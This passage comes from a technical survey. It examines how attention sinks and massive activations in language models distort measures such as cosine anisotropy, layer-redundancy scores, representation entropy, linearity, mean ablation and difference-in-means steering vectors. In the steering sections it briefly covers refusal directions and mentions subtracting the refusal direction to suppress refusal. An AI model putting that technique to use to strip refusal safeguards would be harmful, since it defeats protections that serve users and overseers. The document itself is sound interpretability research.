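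| Model | Average cosine, random sentences | Largest coordinate's share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 15.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.466 | 3.2% |
| E5-large (trained for comparison) | 0.696 | 0.2% |
| all-MiniLM-L6 (trained for comparison) | 0.018 | 0.4% |

In nine of the models, including the first three in the table, one coordinate accounted for more than 1% of the variance. When Parupudi removed the top ten principal components from these models' vectors, the correlation between cosine scores and the datasets' labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417. Before the removal, comparing coordinates by rank had worked better than cosine on these models. Removing the top components erased 87% of the advantage of the best alternative to cosine, while removing ten random directions erased only 10%. In the other ten models, removing the top components lowered the correlation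 by 0.014, because those directions carried useful information.

The Qwen and Mistral vectors come from the last token of each sentence, so a sink at the first position can't have entered them directly. Cosine similarity works well on E5-large even though its average cosine is higher than Qwen's, so a high average cosine doesn't by itself show that outlier dimensions are distorting comparisons. The most famous result comes from GPT-2, which is an extreme case. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* found that the largest coordinate held between 1% and 17% of the variance in the current models it examined.

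The raw average cosine differs widely between models. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports an average of around 0.2 between the last tokens of different prompts in Llama and Mistral models, and around 0.8 in a Pythia model. Timkey and van Schijndel's decomposition could show how much of that gap comes from a few coordinates.

### Scores that call layers redundant

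Average cosine similarity is now also used to decide which layers a model can do without. In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced a score called Block Influence, which is one minus the cosine similarity between a position's vector before and after a layer, averaged over positions and texts. They remove the layers with the lowest scores, since these barely change the vectors' direction. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) still uses this approach, labeling certain layers "idle" when the similarity exceeds 95%.

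A single sink has little effect on this average. Suppose ordinary positions have a cosine of 0.95 in a 128-token text. In most middle layers the sink's vector hardly changes, so its cosine is about 1 and the average stays at 0.950. In the layer that creates the massive activation, the sink's cosine may be near zero, which lowers the average to 0.943 and raises Block Influence from 0.050 to 0.057. That is enough to change the order of layers with similar scores, but not enough to make a layer that changes its input substantially seem to leave it almost unchanged.

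An outlier dimension that is large at every position could bias the average far more. Suppose the dimension is constant and makes up 90% of each vector's squared length. If the remaining coordinates have a cosine similarity of only 0.5 before and after a layer, the layer still scores 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. That is right at the threshold for "idle", even though the layer substantially changed the rest of the vector. It is unclear how often this happens, but in most of the models Macocco and colleagues studied, the outlier dimensions are concentrated in the last layer, which would limit the effect on middle layers.

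No published study appears to have recomputed these layer scores without sinks or outlier dimensions, so the bias remains theoretical. The nearest test is on vision models. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) scores layers once over all tokens and once with special tokens and image patches weighted equally, and finds that cosine similarity agrees well with the measured damage from removing layers. For language models, *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) argues that cosine similarity often misrepresents a layer's importance, and gets better results by measuring the effect on accuracy directly.

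Evidence that does not depend on cosine similarity also supports the broader claim that some layers are redundant. *GatePrune* (2025) reports that a 13-billion-parameter Llama model had comparable accuracy after ShortGPT removed 4 of its 40 blocks. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that heads that attend mostly to BOS are concentrated in deeper layers, and that removing them changes accuracy very little. A corrected score might therefore change which layers look most redundant without overturning the finding that some layers are redundant.

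## Representation entropy and the dip in the middle layers

Researchers also compare layers by how many directions a text's vectors spread over. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) measured this spread with an entropy. The entropy fell sharply in the middle layers of the language model Pythia-410M and then recovered. They took the dip as a sign that these layers compress the text, keeping what matters and discarding noise. But this entropy weights each token by the squared length of its vector, so a long sink vector at the first position can produce the same dip even if all the other vectors stay as spread out as before.

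### Measuring spread with entropy

Write the vectors of one text as a matrix X with one row per token. Its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … describe how the rows' total squared length divides among perpendicular directions, and σ₁² is the most that any single direction can hold. Each direction's share is

pⱼ = σⱼ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …),

and the matrix-based entropy is

H(X) = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ.

With natural logarithms, H is measured in nats. It is zero when all rows lie along one line and log r when they spread evenly over r directions, so exp(H) is an effective number of directions. Skean and colleagues define a wider family, log(Σ pⱼ^q) / (1 − q), which approaches H as q approaches 1, and they usually set q = 1. The largest share, p₁, is the singular-value anisotropy. Unlike average cosine similarity, it gives long vectors more weight than short ones. Neither definition involves subtracting the mean,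 so a direction that all tokens share also lowers the entropy.

On Wikipedia text, Pythia-410M's representation entropy had a deep dip in the middle layers, while BERT's stayed high throughout. Mamba, which carries a running state forward instead of using attention, had a flatter curve than Pythia. The dip was deeper in larger Pythia models and deepened during training. AIM, an image model that predicts patches in order, also had a dip. Skean and colleagues therefore attribute the dip to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each item from the earlier ones, and call the dip an information bottleneck. In information-bottleneck theory, a good representation keeps information about what the model has to predict and drops the rest.

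Low entropy alone doesn't show that a layer has lost information. Multiplying one token's vector by 100 makes the entropy collapse but loses no information, since dividing by 100 undoes it. Directions with little variance can also matter a lot to the model's predictions. In *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026), eight directions held 95% of the variance in a model with 768 coordinates, but keeping only those eight raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441.

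### Why one long vector is enough

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that a single long row forces the entropy down. Let M be the squared length of the first row x₀, R the total squared length of all the other rows, and c = M/R. Let θᵢ be the angle between x₀ and another row xᵢ, and define the alignment

a = (1/R) · Σ ‖xᵢ‖² cos²θᵢ.

This is 0 when all the other rows are perpendicular to x₀ and 1 when they all lie along its line. The theorem is

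σ₁² ≥ M + aR.

The proof looks at one direction, that of x₀. The first row contributes all of M there, and each other row contributes ‖xᵢ‖² cos²θᵢ, which adds up to aR. Since σ₁² is the most that any direction holds, it must be at least this large. Dividing by the total, M + R, gives

p₁ ≥ p = (c + a) / (c + 1).

The remaining directions share at most 1 − p, and the entropy is highest when they share it equally. With r directions in all,

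H(X) ≤ −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(r − 1).

If c = 99 in a 128-token text whose other vectors have equal lengths, the first vector is about 112 times as long as each of the others. With no alignment and r = 128, p is 0.99 and the three terms are 0.010, 0.046 and 0.048. The entropy is then at most about 0.10 nats, compared with log 128 = 4.85 nats for an even spread, and the effective number of directions is at most 1.11.

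This cap holds whatever the other 127 tokens do. The entropy reaches it only when their vectors are equally long and all perpendicular, which is as uncompressed as they can be:

| The other 127 vectors | Entropy with the first row | Entropy without it |
|---|---|---|
| All perpendicular to one another | 0.10 | 4.84 |
| All on one line, perpendicular to the first vector | 0.06 | 0 |
| All on the first vector's line | 0 | 0 |

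If every token but the first collapses completely, the entropy changes by at most 0.10 nats when the first token's row is included and by 4.84 nats when it is excluded.

The cap on entropy rises with text length. At 1,024 tokens, the same ratio of vector lengths allows at most 0.79 nats out of a possible 6.93, so the depth of a reported dip depends on text length as well as on the model. The theorem also assumes a single massive row. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues note that real models can have several, in which case the text's representations would stay close to a few directions instead of one.

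### The dip in trained models

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tracked the entropy, the norm of the first token and the share of heads with a sink in six models, using 7,500 school maths problems. The entropy dropped in the layers where the first token's norm jumped. Across models, layer-to-layer changes in entropy and norm had a correlation of −0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.18. The correlation between changes in norm and changes in sinks one layer later was weaker, at 0.58. Llama 3 8B was an exception, because its BOS vector is huge in almost every layer, so there are few changes to correlate. The pattern also appeared on code, web prose and harder maths problems, and in single-prompt checks of models with 70 to 120 billion parameters.

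Entropy also dips in Gemma 7B, but the norms change differently. The BOS norm is high from the start, and the other tokens' norms shrink in the middle layers. The theorem still predicts the dip because only the ratio c matters.

In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the measured entropy nearly equalled the theoretical cap, and the alignment term contributed little. This is good evidence that the massive activation produces the dip in the full matrix. But we can learn little from it about the other tokens, because when the cap is close to zero, any arrangement of them gives an entropy close to the cap.

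### Changing the model or changing the statistic

To test whether the massive activation causes the sinks and the entropy dip, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first layer's feed-forward output in Llama 3 8B, at the BOS position only. The BOS vector then stayed at most twice as long as the others, the sinks disappeared, and the entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. Results were similar in Qwen2 7B and Pythia-410M, where the massive activation builds up in several stages and the dip disappeared only when they removed every stage.

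The paper reports the Llama values in bits but elsewhere calls the same measure "normalized entropy", which usually means a share of the maximum. An entropy of 0.5 bits corresponds to 1.4 effective directions, so the text would be heavily compressed even without a massive activation. If 0.5 instead means half the maximum, it corresponds to about 11 directions in a 128-token text.

It is easy to mistake this experiment for a simpler one, leaving the BOS row out of the statistic. Removing the massive activation changes the rest of the computation: heads lose their sink, attend to other tokens and write different vectors. Leaving out the row changes nothing in the model. It shows whether the ordinary tokens are compressed when the model runs normally. For Llama 3 8B, the combinations are:

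| | BOS row included | BOS row left out |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | 0.02 | not reported |
| Massive activation removed | 0.4–0.5 | not reported, probably similar |

The bottom two values should be similar because a vector at most twice the usual length has little influence on the total. The top-right value is the important one because a value near 0.5 would mean that the dip comes almost entirely from one row, while a value near 0.02 would mean that the ordinary tokens are compressed too. Skean and colleagues don't describe leaving out the first token, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues include it throughout.

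### Evidence on the remaining tokens

Delisle and Tan's PC1 shares give rough bounds on the entropy. In layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, PC1's share is 99.7% with all positions included, so the entropy is at most about 0.05 nats. Without the longest vectors, which occur at about one position per text, the share is 2.9%. Entropy is never below −log p₁, where p₁ is PC1's share, so it is then at least 3.5 nats. Nearly all of the collapse in that layer therefore came from those vectors.

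In Pythia-160M, by contrast, PC1 still explained 80.0% of the variance when the first position was left out. That caps the entropy at 1.8 nats out of a possible 6.6, so dropping the first row would not have removed the dip. These calculations pool many texts and subtract the mean, so they only approximate the entropy of a single text.

Other sinks can keep the entropy low, and so can outlier dimensions. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) found dimensions in GPT-2 Medium whose values are extreme at every position, though most extreme at the first.

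*Model Internal Sleuthing* comes close to the missing test because it uses only the vector at the last token of each chosen word, which would leave out BOS. That would explain why it found Llama 3 8B's variance so spread out, even though the model's entropy falls to 0.02 when BOS is included. One or two components still dominated the middle layers of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B, possibly because an ordinary word can come first in those models and become the sink.

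Skean and colleagues also measured entropy at each step inside a layer. They found only mild compression in the inputs and outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks, but entropy dropped markedly once those outputs were added to the residual stream. They suggest that residual connections filter out noise. A massive activation is a simpler explanation, since it stays in the stream and most blocks add little to it. The blocks receive only a normalized copy of the stream, so their inputs are much less compressed than the stream's entropy suggests.

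Normalizing the vectors does not always remove the dip. In *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, Eliasof (2026) ran 14 models on multiple-choice questions, subtracted each prompt's mean vector, and computed exp(H) at several depths. The minimum fell between the first and last layers in 99.97% of 19,880 cases, and in 91.3% when Eliasof also rescaled the vectors to the same length. Eliasof does not describe masking the first token.

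This is weaker evidence of real compression than it seems, because subtracting the mean before rescaling makes the ordinary vectors look more alike than they are. In the earlier example of 127 random vectors and one sink, that effect alone lowers the effective number of directions from about 127 to 38.

Other results from Eliasof are also consistent with a sink causing the dip. In a layer-by-layer check of three models, no prompt edit moved the minimum to a different layer. The dip was absent before training. At the minimum, attention raised the effective number of directions and the feed-forward block lowered it. If feed-forward blocks learn to write a nearly constant vector, that would produce all of these results, but real compression might too.

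Some evidence suggests that the ordinary tokens do become more alike. *OrthoRank* (2025) compared the directions of normalized vectors in Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, and found that other tokens gradually align with the sink in the layers after it appears. A shared direction would lower the entropy even without the first row. But the alignment grows with depth, while the entropy recovers in the late layers, so alignment alone can't explain the dip's shape. Skean and colleagues also found that replacing more of a text's tokens with repeats sharply lowers Pythia-410M's entropy in the middle layers, which suggests that the other tokens affect the entropy to some extent.

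### Near-perfect linearity between layers

A sink can inflate another layer statistic in much the same way. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, asked how well a single linear map turns one layer's vectors into the next layer's. They subtract the mean from each layer's matrix and scale the whole matrix to a total squared length of one. Calling the results X̃ and Ỹ, the score is

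1 − min_A ‖X̃A − Ỹ‖²,

where A ranges over all linear maps. Scores were close to 1 in every model they tested, including GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM models, and they report a typical value of 0.99.

Scaling the whole matrix doesn't change a sink's share of the total. In the 128-token example, the sink's direction holds 98.7% of the variance. If the sink stays the same between two layers, a map that gets only this direction right scores 0.987, even if the layer scrambles all the other tokens. A score of 0.99 could therefore carry almost no information about ordinary tokens.

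The score could also be high without a sink. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and if that output is a tenth as long as the stream, a map that changes nothing scores about 0.99. Razzhigaev and colleagues recognize this, and when they subtracted the previous layer's vectors to test only what each layer had added, linearity fell considerably. They also found that linearity gradually declines during pretraining, which is hard to explain by a sink that forms early and persists.

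They describe no step that leaves out BOS, and no one seems to have published the score without sink positions, so we don't know how much of the 0.99 comes from sinks. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026) still uses the score, applying it separately to the text and image tokens of models that read both. Such scores need many more tokens than coordinates, because some linear map will nearly always fit perfectly when there are fewer tokens than coordinates.

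Tests of model behaviour avoid these problems. Razzhigaev and colleagues removed a few of the most linear layers without much loss of performance. *Variance Is Not Importance* found that replacing the last block of Mistral 7B with a linear map raised perplexity by only 1.71, but replacing five blocks in sequence raised it by 151. The paper's own linearity measure was about 0.95 for GPT-2's blocks, but only 0.17 for Mistral's first block and between 0.45 and 0.64 for the middle blocks it lists. Some layers are close to linear on typical inputs, but the evidence that transformers in general are nearly linear is much weaker.

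### Whether the compression is real

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues regard the dip as a real part of the model's processing rather than a measurement error. In their view, massive activations divide that processing into three phases. In roughly the first 20% of layers, tokens exchange information broadly. A massive activation then appears, sinks absorb much of the attention, and the model works with a compressed representation until about 85% of the way through the layers. In the last layers, the tokens' norms become more equal and attention shifts to nearby or other specific positions.

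The attention patterns support part of this account. The researchers' score for how evenly each token spreads its attention fell from above 0.7 in the early layers to 0.3–0.4 once massive activations appeared. The activation clearly affects what the model does, so it remains relevant even when its row is excluded from a statistic.

But tokens can exchange less information without their vectors being compressed. If sinks stop tokens from blending together, as Barbero and colleagues argue, the vectors of ordinary tokens should be more distinct with a sink than without one. Comparing the entropy of these vectors in the normal and altered models, with BOS excluded from both, would test this. For now, there is strong evidence that the massive activation causes the dip, but only weak evidence that ordinary tokens lose information in those layers.

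*Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) treats entropy as a guide to how informative a layer is and uses it to choose layers for speculative decoding. In this technique, a predictor that needs little compute drafts tokens for the full model to check. In Llama 3.1 8B, the entropy starts high, drops sharply and peaks around layer 27, so the method also requires the chosen layer to come after the middle. If BOS causes the drop, the later peak may partly reflect where BOS stops dominating.

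The best evidence for useful compression comes from embedding tasks, which use a model's internal vectors to classify or cluster texts, for example. Skean and colleagues tested 32 of these tasks and found that a middle layer beat the last layer in nearly every one, with average gains of 2% to 16%. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found the best results at 25–75% of the model's depth, within the phase they identify as compressed, while next-token prediction kept improving through the last layer.

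The overlap is weak evidence of a link, because the compressed phase covers about two thirds of the network and almost any peak near the middle would fall inside it. Middle layers also did best in BERT and Mamba, which lack Pythia's deep dip. The image models give the link some support, but only one of them, AIM, had a dip. AIM also peaked in the middle, while four models with other training objectives kept improving to their last layer. Another possible explanation for the peak is that the last layers specialize in predicting the next token, which would make them worse for other tasks whether or not the middle layers compress anything.

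BOS attends only to itself, so its vector is the same for every text and carries no information about the text. The vector therefore can't directly make the middle layers useful, but it could help indirectly by changing how the other tokens exchange information. Scoring embeddings from the altered models would test this, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report only those models' entropy, sinks and norms.

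## Mean activations and steering vectors

The mean activation is the simplest average over positions. Researchers subtract it to centre data, substitute it for a component's output to test what the component does, and subtract one mean from another to get a direction that changes the model's behaviour. In a text of T tokens, a sink whose activation has norm m adds a vector of norm m/T to the mean. How much harm this does depends on how researchers use the mean.

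### What the mean contains

Tuomi (2026) writes in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* that in models with strong massive activations, the mean lies largely in the same few coordinates as those activations. As evidence, Tuomi cites Hengjie Cao and colleagues, who trained models with the Qwen3 design from scratch and traced the largest outliers late in training mostly to a mean shared by all tokens. Tuomi also found that in models with gated feed-forward blocks, the mean's largest coordinates were the ones with massive activations.

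This doesn't yet show that sinks distort the mean. A coordinate of the mean can be large because of a single enormous value at one position, or because an outlier dimension is moderately large at every position. Hengjie Cao and colleagues' result suggests the second cause, since they explain the outliers by the mean rather than the reverse. If so, leaving out the first token would change the mean little.

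Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model, is an exception. Tuomi averaged the normalized input to the feed-forward block, leaving out the opening positions of each document, where the sink is. In the middle layers, the cosine similarity between this mean and the directions of the massive activations was at most 0.27. The 20 largest outlier dimensions of the last layer accounted for 10–23% of the mean's squared length, far more than the 0.8% expected by chance.

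Ordinary tokens in Phi-2 share a direction. With the opening positions still excluded, the norm of the mean before normalization was 33–44% of the average activation norm. If ordinary vectors have norm 10, as in the earlier example, their shared component has norm 3.3 to 4.4. A sink of norm 1,000 would contribute more than this to the mean in any text shorter than about 230 tokens, and less in any text longer than about 300.

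The mean also has a function in the model. Tuomi found that most hidden units in Phi-2's feed-forward blocks stay off because their input weights point against the mean. Removing the mean's direction from the input to layer 10 made about nine times as many units fire strongly. It also changed the predicted word probabilities by a KL divergence of 0.52, compared with 0.022 when the same amount was removed along a random direction. Removing the mean's direction at every measured layer from layer 6 onwards raised the divergence to 4.38. Centring a dataset for analysis has none of these effects, because the model never runs on the centred vectors.

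### Replacing massive activations with zero or with their mean

To learn what a part of a model does, researchers often ablate it: they overwrite its output and measure how much worse the model performs. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with an average over many texts, which removes information about the current text but keeps whatever is constant across texts. The choice matters a lot for massive activations because they are almost entirely constant.

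Sun, Chen and colleagues compared the two in Llama 2 7B and 13B. Setting the massive activations to zero in one layer ruined the models, while setting them to their average values did almost no harm. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* repeated the test on 18 models, one of which turned out to have no massive activations. It took the averages from 100 texts, with one average for first tokens and another for later positions, and then measured perplexity on other datasets. These are some of the results on Wikipedia text:

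| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| OLMo 7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

The average restores perplexity to the second decimal in all six models, which is strong evidence that the exact value carries almost no information about the text. Models vary in how much they depend on the constant, as the earlier zeroing results showed, and the paper found no reliable way to predict this. Models whose massive activations appear and vanish abruptly, staying level in between, tended to degrade most under zeroing, but Gemma 7B doesn't follow that pattern and degraded more than any model in the table.

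### One mean for all positions or one for each

The test works because it averages only where massive activations occur. The largest activation in Llama 2 7B averages about 2,557 there, but spread over all the positions of a 4,096-token text, it comes to less than 1. Setting the first token's activation to the smaller value would be almost the same as setting it to zero.

In short texts, a single pooled mean also damages the other positions. Suppose a researcher replaces the output of the feed-forward block that creates the sink with its mean over all positions in 128-token texts. Every position then receives 7.8 units in the sink's direction. The first position needs 1,000 units, so the model loses its sink. At the other 127 positions, 7.8 units is nearly as large as the activations themselves, which have a length of 10, so ordinary tokens become a little more like sinks. The measured drop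 in performance combines the effects of these two errors with the loss of whatever the block does for ordinary tokens.

| Replacement | Sink component at the first position | Sink component elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| One mean over all positions | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| One mean that leaves out the first position | about 0 | about 0 |
| A separate mean for each position | 1,000 | about 0 |
| One mean that leaves out the first position, with that position left unablated | 1,000 | about 0 |

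Masking the first token when computing the mean is not enough, because the sink disappears completely if the researcher still overwrites the first position with that mean. Computing a separate mean for each position avoids this but requires more texts, since each text supplies only one vector per position. It also fails for a sink at a full stop, because the full stop's position varies between texts. Grouping positions by whether they carry a massive activation, as *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* did, handles both kinds of sink.

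Tuomi's experiments on Phi-2 do not modify the opening positions. In one experiment, replacing the massive-activation coordinates with constants at layer 16 raised the prediction loss by 0.086 nats (about a 9% increase in perplexity). Removing the whole mean direction at the same layer raised the loss by 0.493 nats. The 0.086-nat increase is still well above the near-zero increase in the table of perplexities, probably because these coordinates also vary in useful ways at ordinary positions.

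The choice of mean should matter little for most components, because they add almost nothing to the massive coordinates. It should matter most for the early block that writes the massive activation and the late blocks that cancel it.

### When a sink cancels out of a steering vector

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make it refuse more often. The usual recipe is the difference in means. It takes a set A of texts that show the behaviour and a set B of texts that don't, and computes

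v = mean of A's activations − mean of B's activations.

While the model generates text, the researcher adds αv to the residual stream at a chosen layer, where α sets the strength.

The subtraction removes whatever the two means have in common, which may include the sink. Let s be the sink's vector, assumed constant, and let p_A and p_B be the shares of positions that are sinks in each set. If the ordinary positions have means u_A and u_B, then

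v = (p_A − p_B)s + (1 − p_A)u_A − (1 − p_B)u_B.

When the shares are equal, the sink term vanishes and v = (1 − p)(u_A − u_B). This vector has the same direction as the difference between the ordinary means but is slightly shorter. When the shares differ, the sink term has length |p_A − p_B| · m, and collecting more texts of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

With one sink per text, the sink's share of the tokens is 1/T, where T is the text's length. Suppose the texts in A have 50 tokens, those in B have 100, and the sink's norm is 1,000. The sink contributes 1,000/50 = 20 to one mean and 1,000/100 = 10 to the other, so subtracting the means leaves a residue of length 10, the same length as an ordinary activation. If the useful difference has length 3 and is perpendicular to the sink, the steering vector has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the sink and only 0.29 with the intended direction.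 The residue shrinks to 1 for texts of 500 and 1,000 tokens, and to 0.9 for texts of 100 and 110.

The sink's share of the mean also depends on how the texts are weighted. If the researcher pools all tokens, the share depends only on the average text length. If each text gets equal weight, the share is the average of 1/T, where T is a text's length in tokens, so short texts raise it. Suppose every text in A has 100 tokens, while half of B's have 50 and half have 150. Pooling tokens gives both sets a share of 1%, so the sink cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other. Weighting texts equally gives shares of 1% and 1.33%, which leaves a residue of about 3.3 if the sink's activation is 1,000.

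The direction of s seems stable, but its magnitude is less so. In a speech recognition model built on Llama, *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) found that later sink tokens pointed in nearly the same direction as BOS from layer 2 onwards, while ordinary tokens were at right angles to them. In Llama 2 7B, the massive activations at the first full stop or line break are less than a third as large as those at the first token. The difference in mean activations between lists and running prose could therefore contain a residue from the sinks even when the texts are equally long, if one contains more of these smaller sinks.

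Random variation is a minor problem by comparison. The largest activation in Llama 2 7B has a standard deviation of 141, so the mean activations of two sets of 128 texts, each text 100 tokens long, would differ by chance by only about 0.2 in that coordinate.

Common checks on steering vectors could miss a residue from attention sinks. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering works better when the activation differences from individual examples point the same way. But if the difference for every pair of texts combined the same residue of length 10 with an unrelated component of length 3, the average cosine similarity between these differences would be about 0.92, even though the pairs shared no concept. Repeating the calculation on new samples doesn't help either, because a constant bias would recur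 in every sample. Braun and colleagues got cosine similarities above 0.99 between vectors from different samples of 200 to 500 examples, which shows only that the sampling noise is small.

### Which positions the methods average over

The best-known steering methods mostly avoid the problem because they read activations late in the text. Contrastive activation addition (Rimsky et al., 2024) appends an answer that does or doesn't match the target behaviour and reads the activation at the answer token.

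Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction, also from 2024, separates harmful requests from harmless ones. It is computed at a single token of the chat template, in the fixed text that follows the user's request. The best token depends on the model. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) used the last token for Gemma 2 2B, the fourth from last for Llama 3.2 3B and the eighth from last for Qwen3 8B.

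Other methods average over the model's whole response. Persona vectors (2025), which represent traits such as sycophancy, are computed this way, and *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) follows the same procedure. The Assistant Axis (2026), which runs between a model's normal assistant state and the states in which it plays other roles, is also computed from response averages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) extracts this axis in 31 languages. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) pools all response tokens, so long responses count for more. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) averages over the prompt instead.

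| Method | Positions | First token included |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | answer token | no |
| Refusal direction | one template token after the request | no |
| Persona vectors | response tokens | no |
| Assistant Axis | response tokens | no |
| Hiramatsu and colleagues | response tokens, pooled across texts | no |
| Cao and colleagues | all prompt tokens, with equal weight per prompt | yes |

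Reading activations at a single late token excludes the first token. The late token is a template token that is the same in both sets, so even if it were a sink, its massive activation would appear in full in both means and cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

Averaging activations over only the response excludes the first token of the sequence, which is in the prompt, but can still include sinks at full stops or line breaks. If 50-token responses in one set each contain a sink of norm 300 and those in the other set contain none, the sinks contribute a vector of norm 6 to the difference between the two means. The risk depends on the model. In Llama 2 13B, only the first token carries massive activations, so averaging over the response leaves them out.

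Cao and colleagues include the first token but avoid most of the problem by running identical prompts through the original and fine-tuned models and subtracting the activations token by token. They wanted to find the direction that a model moves in when someone fine-tunes it on insecure code. Because the prompts are identical, the sink has the same share in both averages, and the subtraction removes all of its contribution except any change that fine-tuning made to the sink itself. If fine-tuning increased the norm of the sink's activation by 5%, a 100-token prompt would leave a residue of 0.5. Applying the same averaging rule to two different sets of prompts would not guarantee equal sink shares.

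### What experiments have measured

Algebra shows that the bias can occur in a steering vector, but no published study appears to have measured how much of a steering vector lies in the massive coordinates, or to have compared steering with and without sink positions. The closest evidence is about how many coordinates a refusal direction needs.

In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) found that 51–54% of the coordinates held 95% of the refusal direction's squared length in four models. Steering with only about half the coordinates preserved nearly all of the effect. They interpret this as sparsity, but a random vector with normally distributed coordinates would need about 55% of them to reach the same threshold. The refusal direction is therefore spread almost as evenly as a random one. A few extreme coordinates could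 hold at most about a quarter of the squared length in Gemma 2 2B and about 7% in Phi-4-mini, if the rest are normally distributed.

Siu and colleagues also found that steering failed after they randomly rotated the refusal direction. This is a weak control because the rotation produces a random direction, and there is no reason to expect a random direction to affect refusal.

Cheng and colleagues discarded 85–96% of the coordinates and kept most of the steering effect. They chose which coordinates to keep by measuring how steering spreads through the model. Even 4% of Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 coordinates is about 90, many more than the handful that usually carry massive activations. Together, the two papers' results make it unlikely that outlier dimensions dominate standard refusal directions. Both papers use late tokens, so their results don't show what happens when an average includes the first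 token.

Cheng and colleagues also held all attention weights at their unsteered values while steering, which reduced performance by only 8.83%. Refusal steering therefore works mostly without changing how much attention goes to sinks.

Tests of rescaling have dealt with unusual examples rather than unusual token positions. Robertson and colleagues scaled each example's difference vector to length one before averaging, so that no example could dominate the mean. They report that such changes to how a steering vector is built helped mainly with concepts whose direction stays stable from one question to the next. Rescaling wouldn't remove what remains of a sink's activation after subtraction, because each difference vector would still point mostly in the sink's direction.

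*Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) tried a more robust estimate of the mean, which gives less weight to examples that look like outliers. In one case the estimator treated the good examples as outliers and moved the steering vector closer to the behaviour that the corrupted examples had introduced. Leaving out known sink positions is safer than relying on an algorithm to identify them.

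### Steering strength relative to the average norm

A steering vector also needs a suitable length, and researchers often set it relative to the average norm of the activations. Hiramatsu and colleagues use

α = c × (mean activation norm),

and add α times a vector of length one, with c chosen separately for each model and layer. If the mean includes a sink, α is too large by an amount that depends on text length. With ordinary vectors of length 10 and a sink of norm 1,000, setting c = 1 gives:

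| Tokens per text | Mean norm | Steering length relative to an ordinary vector |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29.8 | 3.0 times |
| 128 | 17.7 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 1.1 times |

The median norm would be 10 in every row. Hiramatsu and colleagues also avoid the first token here, because they average the norms of response tokens.

Comparisons between languages are more vulnerable to this bias, because the same sentence can take twice as many tokens in one language as in another. Yoo and colleagues set the steering strength in each language from that language's mean norm. If such a mean includes the first token, a 100-token English prompt has a mean norm of 19.9 and its 200-token translation has one of 15.0, so the same coefficient steers English a third more strongly. This couldn't explain their finding that steering away from the assistant persona along a language's own axis produced more harmful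 answers than steering along the English axis, because they compared the two axes at the same strength within each language.

Comparing layers raises the same problem. The mean norm can jump where massive activations appear and fall where they disappear, even if ordinary vectors barely change. A fixed c would then steer the middle layers between those points more strongly, and a researcher might conclude that those layers are easier to steer.

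A twofold or threefold error in steering strength can matter. Cao and colleagues found that increasing the strength first made misaligned answers more common, then less common as the output degenerated. Robertson and colleagues found that some concepts respond only within a narrow range of layers and strengths, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* suggests that the right strength may differ between examples. Searching over strengths corrects any constant error by selecting a smaller c, but the error persists when someone reuses a coefficient on another layer, model or text length.

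Without rescaling, the length of the difference in means sets the steering strength, and a sink residue can inflate that length. In the example with 50-token and 100-token texts, the residue increases it from 3 to 10.4. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between the size of the activation difference and steering success, so a longer vector isn't evidence of a better one. Rescaling the vector doesn't correct its direction. At length 10, the contaminated vector has only 2.9 units in the intended direction.

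Adding a steering vector of ordinary length has little effect on the sink, since a vector of length 10 can turn one of length 1,000 by at most 0.6 degrees. Removing a direction can do much more damage. To suppress refusal, researchers often subtract each activation's component along the refusal direction. If they did this at every position with the contaminated vector, the sink would shrink from 1,000 to 287 and turn about 73 degrees from its original direction. In a model like Llama 2 7B, that could cause the kind of collapse seen when massive activations are set to zero. A researcher would probably notice the collapse, but could easily miss the contamination if they only added the vector.

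## Variance explained and feature importance in sparse autoencoders

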